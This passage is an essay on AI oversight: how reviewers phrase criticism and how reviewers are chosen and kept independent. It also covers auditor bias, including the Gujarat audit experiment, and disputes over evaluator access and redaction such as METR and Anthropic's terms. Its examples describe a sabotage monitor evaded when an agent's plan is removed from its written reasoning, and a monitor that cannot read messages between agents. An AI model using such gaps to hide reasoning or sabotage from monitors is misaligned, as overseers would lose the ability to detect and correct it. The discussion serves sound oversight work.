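The advice that follows applies these findings to reviews of AI systems, where nobody has tested them. The reviewer of the monitor could have written:

> "I would not release the agent on this evidence. According to the report, the monitor catches 98% of sabotage attempts, but the people who built the monitor also wrote all 50 attempts, and in 44 of them the agent states its plan in its written reasoning. I removed the reasoning from 20 of those 44 and reran them, and the monitor missed 9. I'd like you to withdraw the 98% figure. I would change my mind if the monitor caught at least 95 of 100 new attempts, written by people who don't know how it works, in which the agent never states its plan."

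This comment is as severe as the original. It opposes the release in the first sentence and asks the team to withdraw its main result. It leaves out only the remarks about the engineer's honesty and competence, and it adds the evidence and a result that would settle the matter. The engineer can use this information, and she can dispute the objection without attacking the reviewer. She might reply that the agent never works without writing down its reasoning, so the 20 altered attempts are unrealistic.

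The original comment also accused the team of choosing easy attacks on purpose. If the reviewer has evidence of that, such as a message proposing to drop the attacks the monitor missed, he should report it separately to someone who can investigate. He should not soften it into a remark about method, because deliberate selection would cast doubt on the team's other results. Without such evidence, he should leave the accusation out.

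It helps if a reviewer shows a severe comment to a colleague before sending it, because two people can read the same words differently. The colleague should check whether the comment makes any claim about a person, and whether a busy executive would understand from the first two sentences how serious the problem is.

Günter and colleagues advise teams to tackle divisive questions while things are going well and to be wary of them after a failure. Reviewers can follow only the first half of this advice, because an incident has to be investigated when staff feel worst about their work. Postponing the investigation would let memories fade and leave the danger in place. But reviewers can give much of their criticism earlier. If the reviewer had seen the plan for the monitor test before anyone ran it, the engineer would have had no 98% result to defend, and adding harder attacks would have taken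 her an afternoon. After an incident, it probably helps to establish what happened, and in what order, before asking who should have noticed. An investigator can also say what worked, provided it is true. Staff whose logs made it possible to reconstruct the events did something right, and they may be more willing to discuss what went wrong if someone tells them so.

Criticism is harder to take when it comes as a surprise, so the people responsible for the work should see an objection before their superiors or the public do. METR notified the companies in its Frontier Risk Report by sending them a draft of the public text one week before the planned publication date. It did not ask for their approval, but it made small corrections and additions in response to their comments.

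The recipient of an objection should first restate it in a form the reviewer accepts, then concede the point, produce evidence against it or explain why it doesn't matter. Replying "You don't understand how hard this is" does none of these. The reviewer has the same duty, and when an answer is good he should say in writing that he was wrong. Fradera recommends that leaders show in public that they can make mistakes, to make others feel safe, and a reviewer can easily do the same. Once each side has answered the other's best argument, repeating the arguments increases tension without adding information. The two can write down where they still differ and pass the question to whoever has to decide it.

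A manager who dislikes an objection can use these rules to complain about its tone and never answer it. The reviewer who wrote the hostile comment about the monitor was unfair to the engineer, but was right that she had written attacks her own monitor could catch. A developer that discards rude objections will discard some correct ones, perhaps many, since people often lose their tempers after several polite warnings go unanswered. The developer should ask the reviewer to rewrite the comment and have the team start work on the substance in the meantime.

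### When goodwill softens the criticism

Good relations can also do harm. A reviewer who likes the engineer, or hopes to be invited back, might have written that the monitor was impressive and that trying a wider range of attacks could be interesting at some point. This wouldn't offend anyone, but readers wouldn't learn that the monitor missed 9 of 20 attempts.

METR has been unusually frank about this pressure. In the executive summary of its May 2026 Frontier Risk Report, it wrote that its work depends on strong working relationships with companies, and that this affected the design of the exercise and METR's judgment calls. It let companies withdraw silently until they approved the release of any non-public information. It set a relatively high bar for contesting the redactions they requested, and it tried not to invite obvious comparisons between them. In some cases it left out an unflattering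 claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to our core assessment". METR stands by its conclusions, and it takes no payment for its assessments, so money does not explain its restraint.

An evaluator can reasonably leave out weak, marginal claims, but its report will be skewed if the evaluator is stricter with unflattering claims than with flattering ones. Suppose an evaluator has 20 minor findings about a company, all about equally well supported, with 10 favourable and 10 unfavourable. If it publishes all the favourable findings and only 4 of the unfavourable ones, the published findings are still equally sound, but they favour the company 10 to 4 when the full set was evenly split. METR's admission of the pressure alerts readers to this risk, but METR does not say how many claims it left out or whether it held favourable claims to the same standard, so readers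 cannot tell whether this happened.

An evaluator can guard against favouring the company by writing down its findings, and how serious each one is, before discussing them with the company. It can list every finding it later drops or weakens, with the reason, and have a colleague who has no dealings with the company read the list. If nearly all the changes favour the company, the colleague should ask why.

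Trust needs similar care, because it can mean trust in someone's honesty or in their competence. In a release carried by Hospitality Net, Simons describes a group whose members trust each other to be both honest and competent. A reviewer can safely assume that the engineer is honest until there is evidence otherwise, and this makes it easier for both of them to speak plainly. But if he takes her competence for granted and stops checking her work, he is no longer reviewing it. Suppose she tells him that all 50 attempts ran against the current version of the monitor. She may sincerely believe it, even though a script that nobody has updated since the spring was calling an older version. He would find the mistake by opening the configuration file. Simons and Peterson's results do not show whether trust in honesty alone would keep arguments from turning personal as well as trust in both honesty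 and competence.

The two sides will rarely trust each other equally. Developers tend to believe in their own systems, and reviewers get the job partly because they are hard to convince. According to London Business School, Peterson's later research found that groups that mix trusting and untrusting people tend to slide into distrust, conflict and poor performance. Routine checks may reduce that danger. If the reviewer asks for the configuration file behind every important result, whether or not he likes the engineer responsible, she can't infer his opinion of her from the request.

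## Choosing reviewers and securing their independence

When a developer chooses its reviewers, it settles who hires them and who can end their contracts, often months before anyone raises an objection. Courteous wording and routine checks help reviewers and engineers stay on good terms when they disagree, but they do not change those arrangements.

### Internal reviewers, external evaluators or both

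Internal reviewers are faster. They can read a test plan and get it changed within days, while an external evaluator may still be waiting for a contract, a security check and an explanation of how the company stores its logs. External evaluators know the system less well, but their experience with other developers' systems partly makes up for this, and some know more about a specialized subject such as biology.

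Neither internal nor external reviewers always get more candid answers. An engineer may admit a failed test to a colleague she knows well but not to an outsider who might publish it. But an engineer whose manager also supervises that colleague may prefer to tell the outsider. An internal reviewer who opposes a release risks his salary, his promotion and often the value of his shares in the company, whereas an external evaluator mainly risks not being invited back. The external evaluator's findings also carry more weight with the public, which has little reason to believe a company's own staff when they call its model safe, however good their work is.

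An internal reviewer can also find a fault and be overruled. Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron before its collapse in 2001, had a Professional Standards Group to keep its auditors accurate and independent. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) report in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* that the firm's top management overruled the group's recommendations on Enron. An outsider who had read those recommendations would at least have known that Andersen's own experts disagreed with its opinion.

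Anthropic used both internal and external reviewers for its October 2025 sabotage risk report. Its internal Alignment Stress-Testing team, which looks for weaknesses in the company's safety work, reviewed the report, and Anthropic shared a draft of that review with METR, an external evaluator. METR's staff could see what some of the best-informed critics doubted, and could notice if a serious objection disappeared before publication. However, an evaluator who reads the internal review first may look only where the internal team looked. It is safer for the evaluator to write down its own objections before reading the internal review, and then compare the two.

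A developer that can afford both internal and external reviewers should probably use internal reviewers early and continuously, and add external reviewers for any claim it wants the public to rely on. If it can afford only one for such a claim, it should choose the external reviewer, provided that reviewer is independent.

### How dependence biases honest reviewers

Moore and colleagues argue that auditors who knowingly hide faults are the exception. In their view, most auditors who approve bad accounts believe they have judged fairly. Pressure builds gradually, and they do not notice how much it has influenced them.

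Auditors face this pressure partly because the managers whose accounts they examine can hire and dismiss them, and a company is more likely to change auditors after a critical report. Auditors also often take jobs with their clients later. Accounting firms sold their audit clients other services too, such as consulting, and by 1999 non-audit services made up 66% of the major firms' revenue.

These interests affect judgment mainly where the evidence is ambiguous. People look for evidence that supports the conclusion they want, and they scrutinize contrary evidence more closely. Suppose a model did something odd in 100 transcripts, of which 4 clearly show sabotage, 80 clearly do not, and 16 could be read either way. A neutral evaluator who counted half of the ambiguous cases would report 12 instances of sabotage. An evaluator who hoped to be invited back, and gave the model the benefit of the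 doubt in 14 of the 16, would report 6, and she would believe every one of her decisions and be able to defend it.

Experiments support this account. In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) found that a connection with an interested party easily swayed people's judgments, even when they had clear incentives to be objective. Their private judgments were consistent with their public ones, which suggests they believed what they said.

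The 2006 article describes two other habits that bear on AI review. People are more willing to approve someone else's biased proposal than to make one themselves. An evaluator who only comments on a developer's risk report is in the approver's position, so it is worth asking for the evaluator's independent estimate of the risk before sharing the developer's. People also tend to stand by their earlier decisions. An auditor who lets a borderline practice pass one year can object to a slightly worse one the next year only by admitting the first mistake. Similarly, an evaluator who accepted a weak test of one model will find it awkward to reject the same test for its successor.

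Evidence from real audits is weaker than evidence from the laboratory. Moore and colleagues concede that there is only indirect evidence that the power to hire and fire auditors lowers audit quality, and that studies of consulting fees contradict each other. They are also sceptical of disclosure, the cheapest remedy, because advisers who have disclosed a conflict may feel freer to give biased advice, and recipients have trouble discounting that advice by the right amount.

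Moore and colleagues instead propose that auditors sell their clients only audits and serve a fixed term during which the client cannot dismiss them, after which a different firm would take over. Nobody involved in an audit could take a job with the audited company. Auditors would make their own assessments rather than ratify the client's, and a committee of the board, rather than management, would choose them. Most of this would work for AI developers, but compulsory rotation is doubtful. A new evaluator may need months to learn how a company trains and monitors its models, and studies of rotation among accountants have had mixed results.

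### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence that auditors' terms of engagement affect their findings comes from factories in India. From 1996, the most polluting plants in Gujarat had to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant chose and paid a private firm, which was supposed to visit three times a year and measure pollutants in the plant's smoke and waste water. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average, but the work would have cost about 40,000 for a typical textile plant, so many auditors probably didn't take all the measurements.

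Working with the state's pollution regulator, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) changed these terms for a random half of 473 plants and followed both halves for two years (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*). The researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each plant in the treated half and paid the auditors 45,000 rupees per audit from a central pool, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks. If each audit visit had an independent one-in-five chance of a recheck, an auditor who faked the readings on ten visits would have had about an 89% chance of at least one recheck. In the second year, the researchers also tied pay to accuracy, with 52,500 rupees per audit for the more accurate half of the auditors, 40,000 for the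 next quarter and 35,000 for the least accurate quarter.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at some of the untreated plants and found that auditors under the old system had often underreported pollution. Auditors had reported that 93% of plants were within the legal limit for particles in boiler smoke, but 59% of the repeated readings were over it. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' figures were just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. Across all pollutants, the compliance rate auditors reported was 29 percentage points higher than the rate found in the rechecks.

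Under the new terms this gap shrank by about 80%, to roughly 5 points. Firms that worked under both sets of terms at the same time were 18 points less likely to report a reading within the limit under the new ones, so the change did not come from picking more honest firms. Some false reporting continued, since suspiciously many readings still fell just below the limit.

The treated plants also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. The estimate falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 if the most extreme readings are capped. The reduction was clear for water but not for air, and it came mainly from the dirtiest plants, so the share of readings within the limit hardly rose. The dirtiest plants had the most to fear from an accurate report, because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for the worst offenders. It had cut off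 the water or electricity of about one plant in ten during the year before the experiment.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as one package, so we can't tell from the experiment how much each contributed. The pollution that auditors reported at treated plants jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect. But this comparison between years is weaker evidence than the comparison between randomly chosen plants.

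### What AI reviews could copy

Auditors in Gujarat faked reports even though audits were compulsory, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years running, and a firm that filed false reports could lose its certificate. A legal duty to commission audits may not be enough for AI either. Under an Illinois law signed in July 2026, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must commission independent audits of their compliance from January 2028 and publish summaries, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). Unless further rules prevent it, a developer that commissions its own audit can look for a lenient auditor, as the plants did.

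Payment from a central pool looks easiest to copy. Developers could contribute according to their revenue, and a body they do not control could pay evaluators a flat fee that covers the real cost of the work. Random assignment is harder because there are few evaluators to choose from. Andrew Freedman of the nonprofit Fathom told NPR that there are only a few dozen evaluation organisations in the world. Few of them could do any particular job. But even a random draw among three qualified evaluators would remove much of the temptation to be lenient, since leniency would not help any of them win the work. The developer could still object to an evaluator if it gave a reason, such as poor security.

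A second evaluator could repeat a sample of the first one's tests. Paying evaluators for accuracy would be the hardest part to copy, because nobody can check an estimate of the risk of a future catastrophe the way they can check a smoke reading, by measuring again ten days later. It might work for narrow results that others can reproduce, such as how often a monitor misses an attack. A bonus for each fault found would reward trivial objections.

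Much of the false reporting in Gujarat also looks deliberate, so the same remedy may be less effective against unconscious bias. In the 2010 experiments, incentives to be objective did not remove the effect of a connection with an interested party. For AI review, that makes it more important to cut the connection, by changing who chooses and pays the reviewer, than to add a reward for accuracy.

### Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture

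On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to embed outside evaluators. Six days later, the company announced that the consulting firm Accenture would supply some of them. Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, will lead the work, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Faculty's staff will attack the models to find weaknesses, assess whether they behave as intended and test the safeguards around them. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such evaluation.

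Anthropic chose Accenture as its evaluator and pays it directly. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Anthropic gave the "importance and urgency of this work" as its reason and said that funding should come from pooled or government sources in the long term. The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation* notes that the company had proposed the same in a policy framework in June. No such fund existed in September, so Anthropic could wait for one, rely on evaluators with their own funding, or pay an evaluator itself.

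That explains the direct payment better than it explains the choice of firm. In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) had announced a joint business group with Accenture to bring its Claude models to large companies, with training on Claude for about 30,000 Accenture staff. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, according to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026). NPR found that neither company's press release mentioned the possible conflict of interest. Accenture's own investment may add to the pressure, because the firm will presumably recover $1 billion only if AI developers keep hiring it. The deal is not exclusive, so Accenture can also work for Anthropic's competitors, which reduces its dependence on Anthropic but not on AI developers in general.

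On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter asking that embedded evaluators be "meaningfully independent". They wrote that, at a minimum, a frontier AI company should not own or govern the evaluator or have other significant commercial business with it. The minimum also requires that the evaluator accept no payment or reward that depends on its findings. Accenture appears to fail the condition about other business. Nothing public suggests that its fee depends on its findings, and the letter's minimum conditions do not rule out a fixed fee paid by the developer.

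Accenture can hire and train people on a scale that smaller evaluators cannot match. Anthropic could keep that advantage and reduce the conflict without waiting for a government fund. It could place several years' fees with an independent trustee and give up the right to cancel. It could also ask its board or an outside panel to decide whether to renew the contract. Anthropic has written that many details of embedded evaluation are still undecided, so it may yet do some of this.

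### METR and the dispute over its funding

METR takes no payment from AI companies or their staff, so it depends mainly on donors. According to Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR* (2026), these include the Sijbrandij Foundation, Schmidt Sciences, the Pew Charitable Trusts and organisations connected with effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has spent heavily on research into AI risk. In August 2026 METR announced that it had raised $71 million in six months. While Anthropic was settling terms with Accenture, it was also discussing embedded evaluation that METR itself would fund.

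METR says its free access to developers' models and products still gives it a reason to stay on good terms with them. Free access is a smaller problem where developers must provide it, because they cannot withdraw it as punishment. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, developers of the riskiest models should give external evaluators free access for testing, according to Fortune (2026).

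Some critics focus on auditors' donors rather than on the AI companies. Kevin Bass alleged on Substack in September that the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz holds Anthropic shares that help fund METR through philanthropic organisations. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted* repeats the claim without having checked it. Moskovitz has said that the shares are entirely in his foundation and bring him no personal benefit, and the head of Coefficient Giving, one of the organisations Bass named, denied that it had received the shares. Even if Bass were right, a donor's shares would influence METR less directly than a fee from Anthropic would. METR could settle much of the argument by publishing how much of its budget comes from each donor and which donors own stakes in the companies it evaluates.

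The personal ties are better documented, because METR disclosed them itself. It works in a research centre that also hosts AI company staff, and some people directly involved in one of its evaluations had close personal relationships with staff at such companies. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that the rules for accountants would probably require METR to withdraw from reviewing Anthropic. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, makes a similar complaint about the wider field. He attributes the September letter to the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, and describes overlaps in their boards and careers. For example, a METR board member was once a founding adviser to Transluce. None of the letter's minimum conditions concerns friendships, former employers or donors.

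This criticism is serious, since the research on auditors suggests that even slight connections can bias people who take no money. But excluding everyone with a connection would leave few people able to do the work. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that experts' careers have probably crossed. According to a commentary in Fortune (2026), most of the expertise in the safety of advanced AI is inside the companies that build it. METR now has a policy of weighing the skills it needs against possible bias. A stricter but still practical rule would let someone with a close friend or a recent job at a developer explain how its systems work, but have others write the conclusions about it.

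Gyges also objects that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. More money can help with staffing, but the problem of revocable authority also affects Accenture and every other evaluator that a developer admits voluntarily.

### A checklist for choosing reviewers

A developer can answer these questions in writing before a review starts, and an evaluator can publish the answers with its findings.

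- Who selects the reviewer? An outside body is best, and a committee of the board is the next best choice. The team whose work is under review should have no vote.
- Who pays, and how much? The fee should come from a pool if one exists. Otherwise the two sides should fix it in advance, make it high enough to cover the work, and let no part of it depend on the findings.
- Who can dismiss the reviewer? An external evaluator needs a fixed term that the developer can cut short only for a serious breach, such as leaking secrets. For an internal reviewer, dismissal or transfer should need the approval of someone outside the management of the project.
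- What else connects the two sides? The answer should cover other contracts, shareholdings, donors, former jobs and close personal relationships.
- Who may later hire the reviewer? Both sides can agree on a waiting period of, say, a year before the developer recruits anyone who worked on the review. The agreement should also cover buying the whole organisation. OpenAI reportedly considered acquiring Goodfire, now one of its four outside assessors, for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire turned it down, according to thezvi.
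- Does the reviewer have the skill? At least one person on the team should have built or attacked a system of the same kind, and the team should be able to run its own tests rather than only read the developer's results.
- Does the reviewer have enough staff? Two people who can each read 50 transcripts a day need 20 working days for 2,000 transcripts. If the decision is due in five days, they can read a quarter of them, and the developer should add people, move the date or accept a conclusion that covers only what they read.

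## Agreeing on access, confidentiality and the right to publish

Even an independent reviewer will learn little if the developer decides which records to show, and can't tell the public much if the developer edits the report. The terms of the review govern both access and publication. According to Brundage and colleagues, developers usually grant access to non-public information through one-off contracts that the public rarely sees, and developers can strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of an assessment.

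### What to settle before the work starts

The developer and the reviewer need to agree in writing on which documents the reviewer may read, which models it may test, which staff it may interview (and whether a manager may sit in), and how long the work will last. They also need to agree on what the reviewer must keep confidential, what the developer may remove from the report, who decides whether to publish the report, and what happens if either side withdraws.

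It is easier to agree on fair rules before the review, because neither side yet knows what the reviewer will find or which rule will suit it. Suppose a developer and an evaluator agree in March that the developer may remove details of a model's architecture from the report. In May the evaluator discovers that the company's monitor cannot read the messages two agents pass to each other, and the developer asks to cut this finding. The two sides then only have to decide whether the finding describes architecture. Without the March agreement, the developer would be inventing a rule after seeing an embarrassing finding, and the evaluator would suspect a cover-up. Process conflict of this kind is associated with worse team performance, and here it would also delay the repair, since the engineers who should be fixing the monitor might spend the week with lawyers.

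Schedules and access to evidence can change during a review, as they did in the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. METR and Redwood Research first planned to spend two days at OpenAI. According to *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, a Reuters investigation carried by The Indian Express, the work took six days over three visits, and a more complete set of transcripts arrived only on the last visit, after the investigators had pointed out gaps. If the investigators had kept to the original schedule, they would have written their report without those transcripts.

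The contract can set a procedure for requesting further records, since it can't list in advance every record the evaluator will need. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to be free to adjust the scope as issues emerge. For example, the contract might require the developer to answer requests within two working days and allow the evaluator to list any refusals in its report.

### What different levels of access can establish

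Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers can tell how much confidence an audit deserves. They range from time-limited audits of particular systems to continuous verification that would remain reliable even if the company tried to deceive the auditor.

AAL-1 matches best practice as of January 2026, when Brundage and colleagues published their paper. The auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can draw conclusions mainly about the properties of one system. At AAL-2, the auditor sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's claims and examines risks across the whole company. An auditor at AAL-3 assumes still less, and one at AAL-4 can rule out any deception large enough to matter. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for developers of the most capable systems and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading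 few. They consider AAL-3 and AAL-4 technically and organisationally out of reach for now.

Suppose a developer claims that it never rewarded a model for hiding its reasoning during training. An auditor who has only the model and the developer's written answers can test whether the model hides its reasoning, but has to take the claim about training on trust. An auditor with the training records can search them for such a reward, but the developer may not have handed over all the records. To check for missing records, the auditor could compare the computing time in them with the total used by the company's data centres. If the records account for only 90% of the total, the developer has to explain the rest. Even this check would fail if someone had altered the data-centre figures, which is why ruling out deception is much harder than finding an honest mistake.

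More time helps only if the auditor can use it to check what the company provides. An auditor who spends three months reading the company's summaries may have less reason to be confident than one who spends three weeks with the raw logs. Findings also go out of date, sometimes within days. Brundage and colleagues therefore want each audit to state the assumptions behind its conclusions, and each conclusion to lapse automatically when an important assumption no longer holds. A contract could name the events that trigger a new review, such as a new model or a serious incident.

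Developers have preferred to keep more discretion. According to the Frontier Model Forum (2025), they may choose the timing and depth of outside assessment most likely to produce meaningful results, depending on the model, its use, the risk and the assessors' qualifications. This avoids wasting scarce assessors on trivial updates. But it leaves the choice with the company under review, and readers can't tell whether an assessment was shallow because the risk was low or because the developer was reluctant to allow a deeper one.

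### What each side needs to keep secret

Developers fear that embedded evaluators will take a company's methods to its rivals. The Indian Express reports that the measures under discussion included having company employees observe embedded evaluators, and barring an evaluator embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Both would protect secrets, but an engineer is unlikely to admit a failed test to an evaluator while a colleague watches. The ban would also be hard on a field with so few evaluators. If it applied to organisations, it would have prevented METR's assessment of four companies at once, though a ban only on individuals would let METR send different people to each company.

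The worry about leaks is reasonable. In August 2026, METR disclosed in one of its *Updates* that attackers had stolen a key giving access to public models and had later systematically probed its systems for weaknesses. It believes they reached no sensitive information either time. METR (2026) had already described its precautions, which include periodic reviews of who has access to what, advice from outside security experts, and security tests and audits at least once a year. A developer can reasonably demand such measures before sharing anything. But if it demands security that only its largest business partners can afford, it will exclude most independent evaluators.

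Evaluators also have secrets to protect. If a developer sees an evaluator's test questions, it may train its next model on them, perhaps by accident if someone uses a log containing the questions as training data. The model's score could then rise from 60% to 90% without any improvement in the ability being tested. *Position* (2025), a paper on privacy in external evaluation, argues for protecting both sides and explores cryptographic and hardware-based ways to do it.

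Brundage and colleagues suggest two ways to examine material that a developer won't hand over. A few members of the audit team can read it at the company's offices under a stricter confidentiality agreement, an arrangement familiar from other industries. Alternatively, an AI system can analyse it and pass on only a summary, but this requires trust in the system and whoever runs it.

### From approval to redaction

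Under several of its earlier agreements, METR had to submit evaluation reports to the company for review and approval. A company with that right can block a report or approve it only after the evaluator softens it. METR did not treat such reports as formal oversight. When METR published its evaluation of GPT-5 in 2025, its employee Lucas Sato listed what it had redacted, including some longer extracts from the model's reasoning and details of a checklist of assurances. He wrote that the redactions did not affect the conclusions or tone, and that company review was reasonable for a publication not intended as a robust oversight document.

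For the sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) read Anthropic's unredacted text and reviewed two successive versions. Each review has an appendix describing the process and the differences between the versions. Such an appendix at least lets readers see how a text developed, even if the company had a say in the final wording.

The four-company pilot in February and March 2026 gave METR more freedom. No company had a right to approve the industry-wide report, but each could redact or anonymise non-public information about itself. METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it acknowledges that this was a subjective judgment.

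The pilot also let companies withdraw silently, which can distort the results even if every published sentence is true. Suppose six companies join, and the evaluator's private reports are reassuring about four and alarming about two. If those two withdraw, the public reads about four safe companies and never learns that six took part. METR named four participants, but readers cannot tell whether a fifth company started and withdrew. Allowing silent withdrawal was probably reasonable for a first attempt, given the access METR received in return. If the exercise is repeated, companies could keep the right to withdraw silently before testing starts, but not after they have seen their results.

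### The negotiations of autumn 2026

In September 2026, Dario Amodei said that external evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI promised assessors "editorial independence". At the end of the month, six AI companies and President Trump signed an accord that included independent evaluation. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. The one-page accord did not specify how the reviews should work.

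The companies were less generous in private negotiations. Sources told Reuters that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. The talks with Anthropic had changed by 8 October. Anthropic replied that Reuters' account did not match all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, conclusions and publications. OpenAI said that it did not seek to approve the full text of reports, and that its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions.

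On 14 October METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and be open about redactions and limits on access. Anthropic announced its own terms the next day. It is building three tiers of access, according to a Reuters article carried by CNA.

| Tier | Access | Right to publish | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Narrow investigations | Only with Anthropic's approval | SecureBio |
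| Second | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can redact and the evaluator can object publicly | None named |
| Third | Close to an employee's | Similar to the second tier | METR |

SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic says it wants to approve reports by new evaluators while they learn how its models work and both sides establish a working relationship. A new evaluator may well misunderstand something, but a right to comment before publication would be enough to correct factual errors. Anthropic has also said that it will consider giving SecureBio more access and publication rights after this review, which puts pressure on SecureBio to soften its criticism. Anthropic could reduce that pressure by publishing criteria for the decision, based on security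 and accuracy, and letting someone outside the team under review apply them.

The third tier goes further than any earlier arrangement METR has described. Anthropic has no veto, and METR may publicly dispute Anthropic's redactions as long as it does not reveal the redacted material. Anthropic is also encouraging its employees to talk to METR's team as they would to colleagues working on the same risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*.

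An earlier Reuters article, CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, lists customer data, legally privileged information and some details of model architecture as examples of what Anthropic may redact, but the later one says all three are off limits to METR. An evaluator needs to read a passage to judge whether it matters and warn readers that the public text is misleading without it. Otherwise, it can only report that something is missing. Contracts should therefore list what the evaluator may not see separately from what it may see but not publish.

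OpenAI admitted its four outside organisations in November on varying terms, none of which matches METR's access at Anthropic. OpenAI's promise not to require approval of full texts is valuable, but its value depends on what the company counts as confidential. Reuters saw a contract, of a kind AI companies already use, that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Nearly everything an embedded evaluator learns is non-public, so a company that may delete anything non-public can remove most of a report's substance without vetoing it.

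### Anthropic's redactions in METR's November report

METR's assessment of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, published on 5 November 2026, is the clearest test so far of a broad right to redact. If AI systems greatly accelerate the development of their successors, dangerous abilities could arrive sooner than anyone has prepared for. METR studied the question at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, and thezvi quotes its account of its access in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR saw test results for unreleased models, figures on computing power and algorithmic efficiency, internal surveys and analyses, and data on which staff had contributed to progress. It also conducted about 15 interviews, which excluded particularly sensitive topics. In a few cases, Anthropic refused to share information it considered too sensitive.

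METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not have been surprised if the true speedup had been 1.3 times or 3 times. It attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI.

METR then submitted a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The agreement let Anthropic redact any non-public information. METR could still publish its overall conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and say whether the findings depended on the redacted material. In this case, the findings did depend on that material.

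Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check. But he wrote that the details were commercially sensitive, and that publishing exactly what drives the acceleration would give other developers a roadmap, which would worsen the risks that concern METR. He added that METR had complete independence in forming its conclusions, many of which match his own.

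The roadmap argument is serious. If the missing pages describe a training method that halves the computing power needed, a competitor could copy it within weeks. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's lead over its rivals, and Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that the company was planning to sell shares to the public later that month. Outsiders cannot tell which passages Anthropic would have removed for safety alone, or whether less precise figures, such as "between two and four times" instead of an exact number, would have protected the method.

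METR warned that the public has to trust its judgment more than is ideal, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to interpret the evidence. This makes the redactions more harmful, because other experts would be most likely to reach a different conclusion when the evidence is ambiguous.

Readers can still check part of the case. The public version reports that Anthropic's benchmark scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At the earlier rate, the past year's progress would have taken about 23 months (18 to 34 months across the interval). Readers can also judge METR's stated reservations, including that the index favours tasks whose results are easy to verify and that growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Like METR, they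 can give little weight to informal polls in which staff using the newest internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI.

Outsiders can test only the models Anthropic has released, and the newest data points come from unreleased ones. The system card for an earlier release, Haiku 5.5, put the acceleration at about 1.7. METR's figure is higher because it includes newer internal models. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic finished training three of these between July and October. If Anthropic releases them, others can measure whether they are as capable as the report implies. Anthropic has also promised its own analysis, but this will be only a partial check because the company chooses what to include.

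Readers have to take other conclusions almost wholly on trust. METR found no significant bottleneck that would halt progress in the next 12 months, but the public version of its report lacks the analysis behind this, and METR's view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more. Its estimate that AI use accounts for roughly 80% of the current acceleration is also hard to assess. Such judgments can have practical consequences. After reading the report and Anthropic's safety policy, Ajeya Cotra of METR thought the company had already crossed the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration". A member of the public who wanted to dispute this would lack most of the relevant evidence.

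There is some reason to trust METR here. According to thezvi, its team had not expected a substantial acceleration, so the evidence seems to have changed their minds. He would have preferred fewer redactions but accepts them if the report could not have appeared without them. He also suggests that Congress obtain the full text. A less drastic remedy would be for a government body or another evaluator to read both versions in confidence and state publicly whether the removed passages fit the agreed categories and support METR's conclusions. This would not expose any method to competitors, and readers would no longer have to rely on METR alone.

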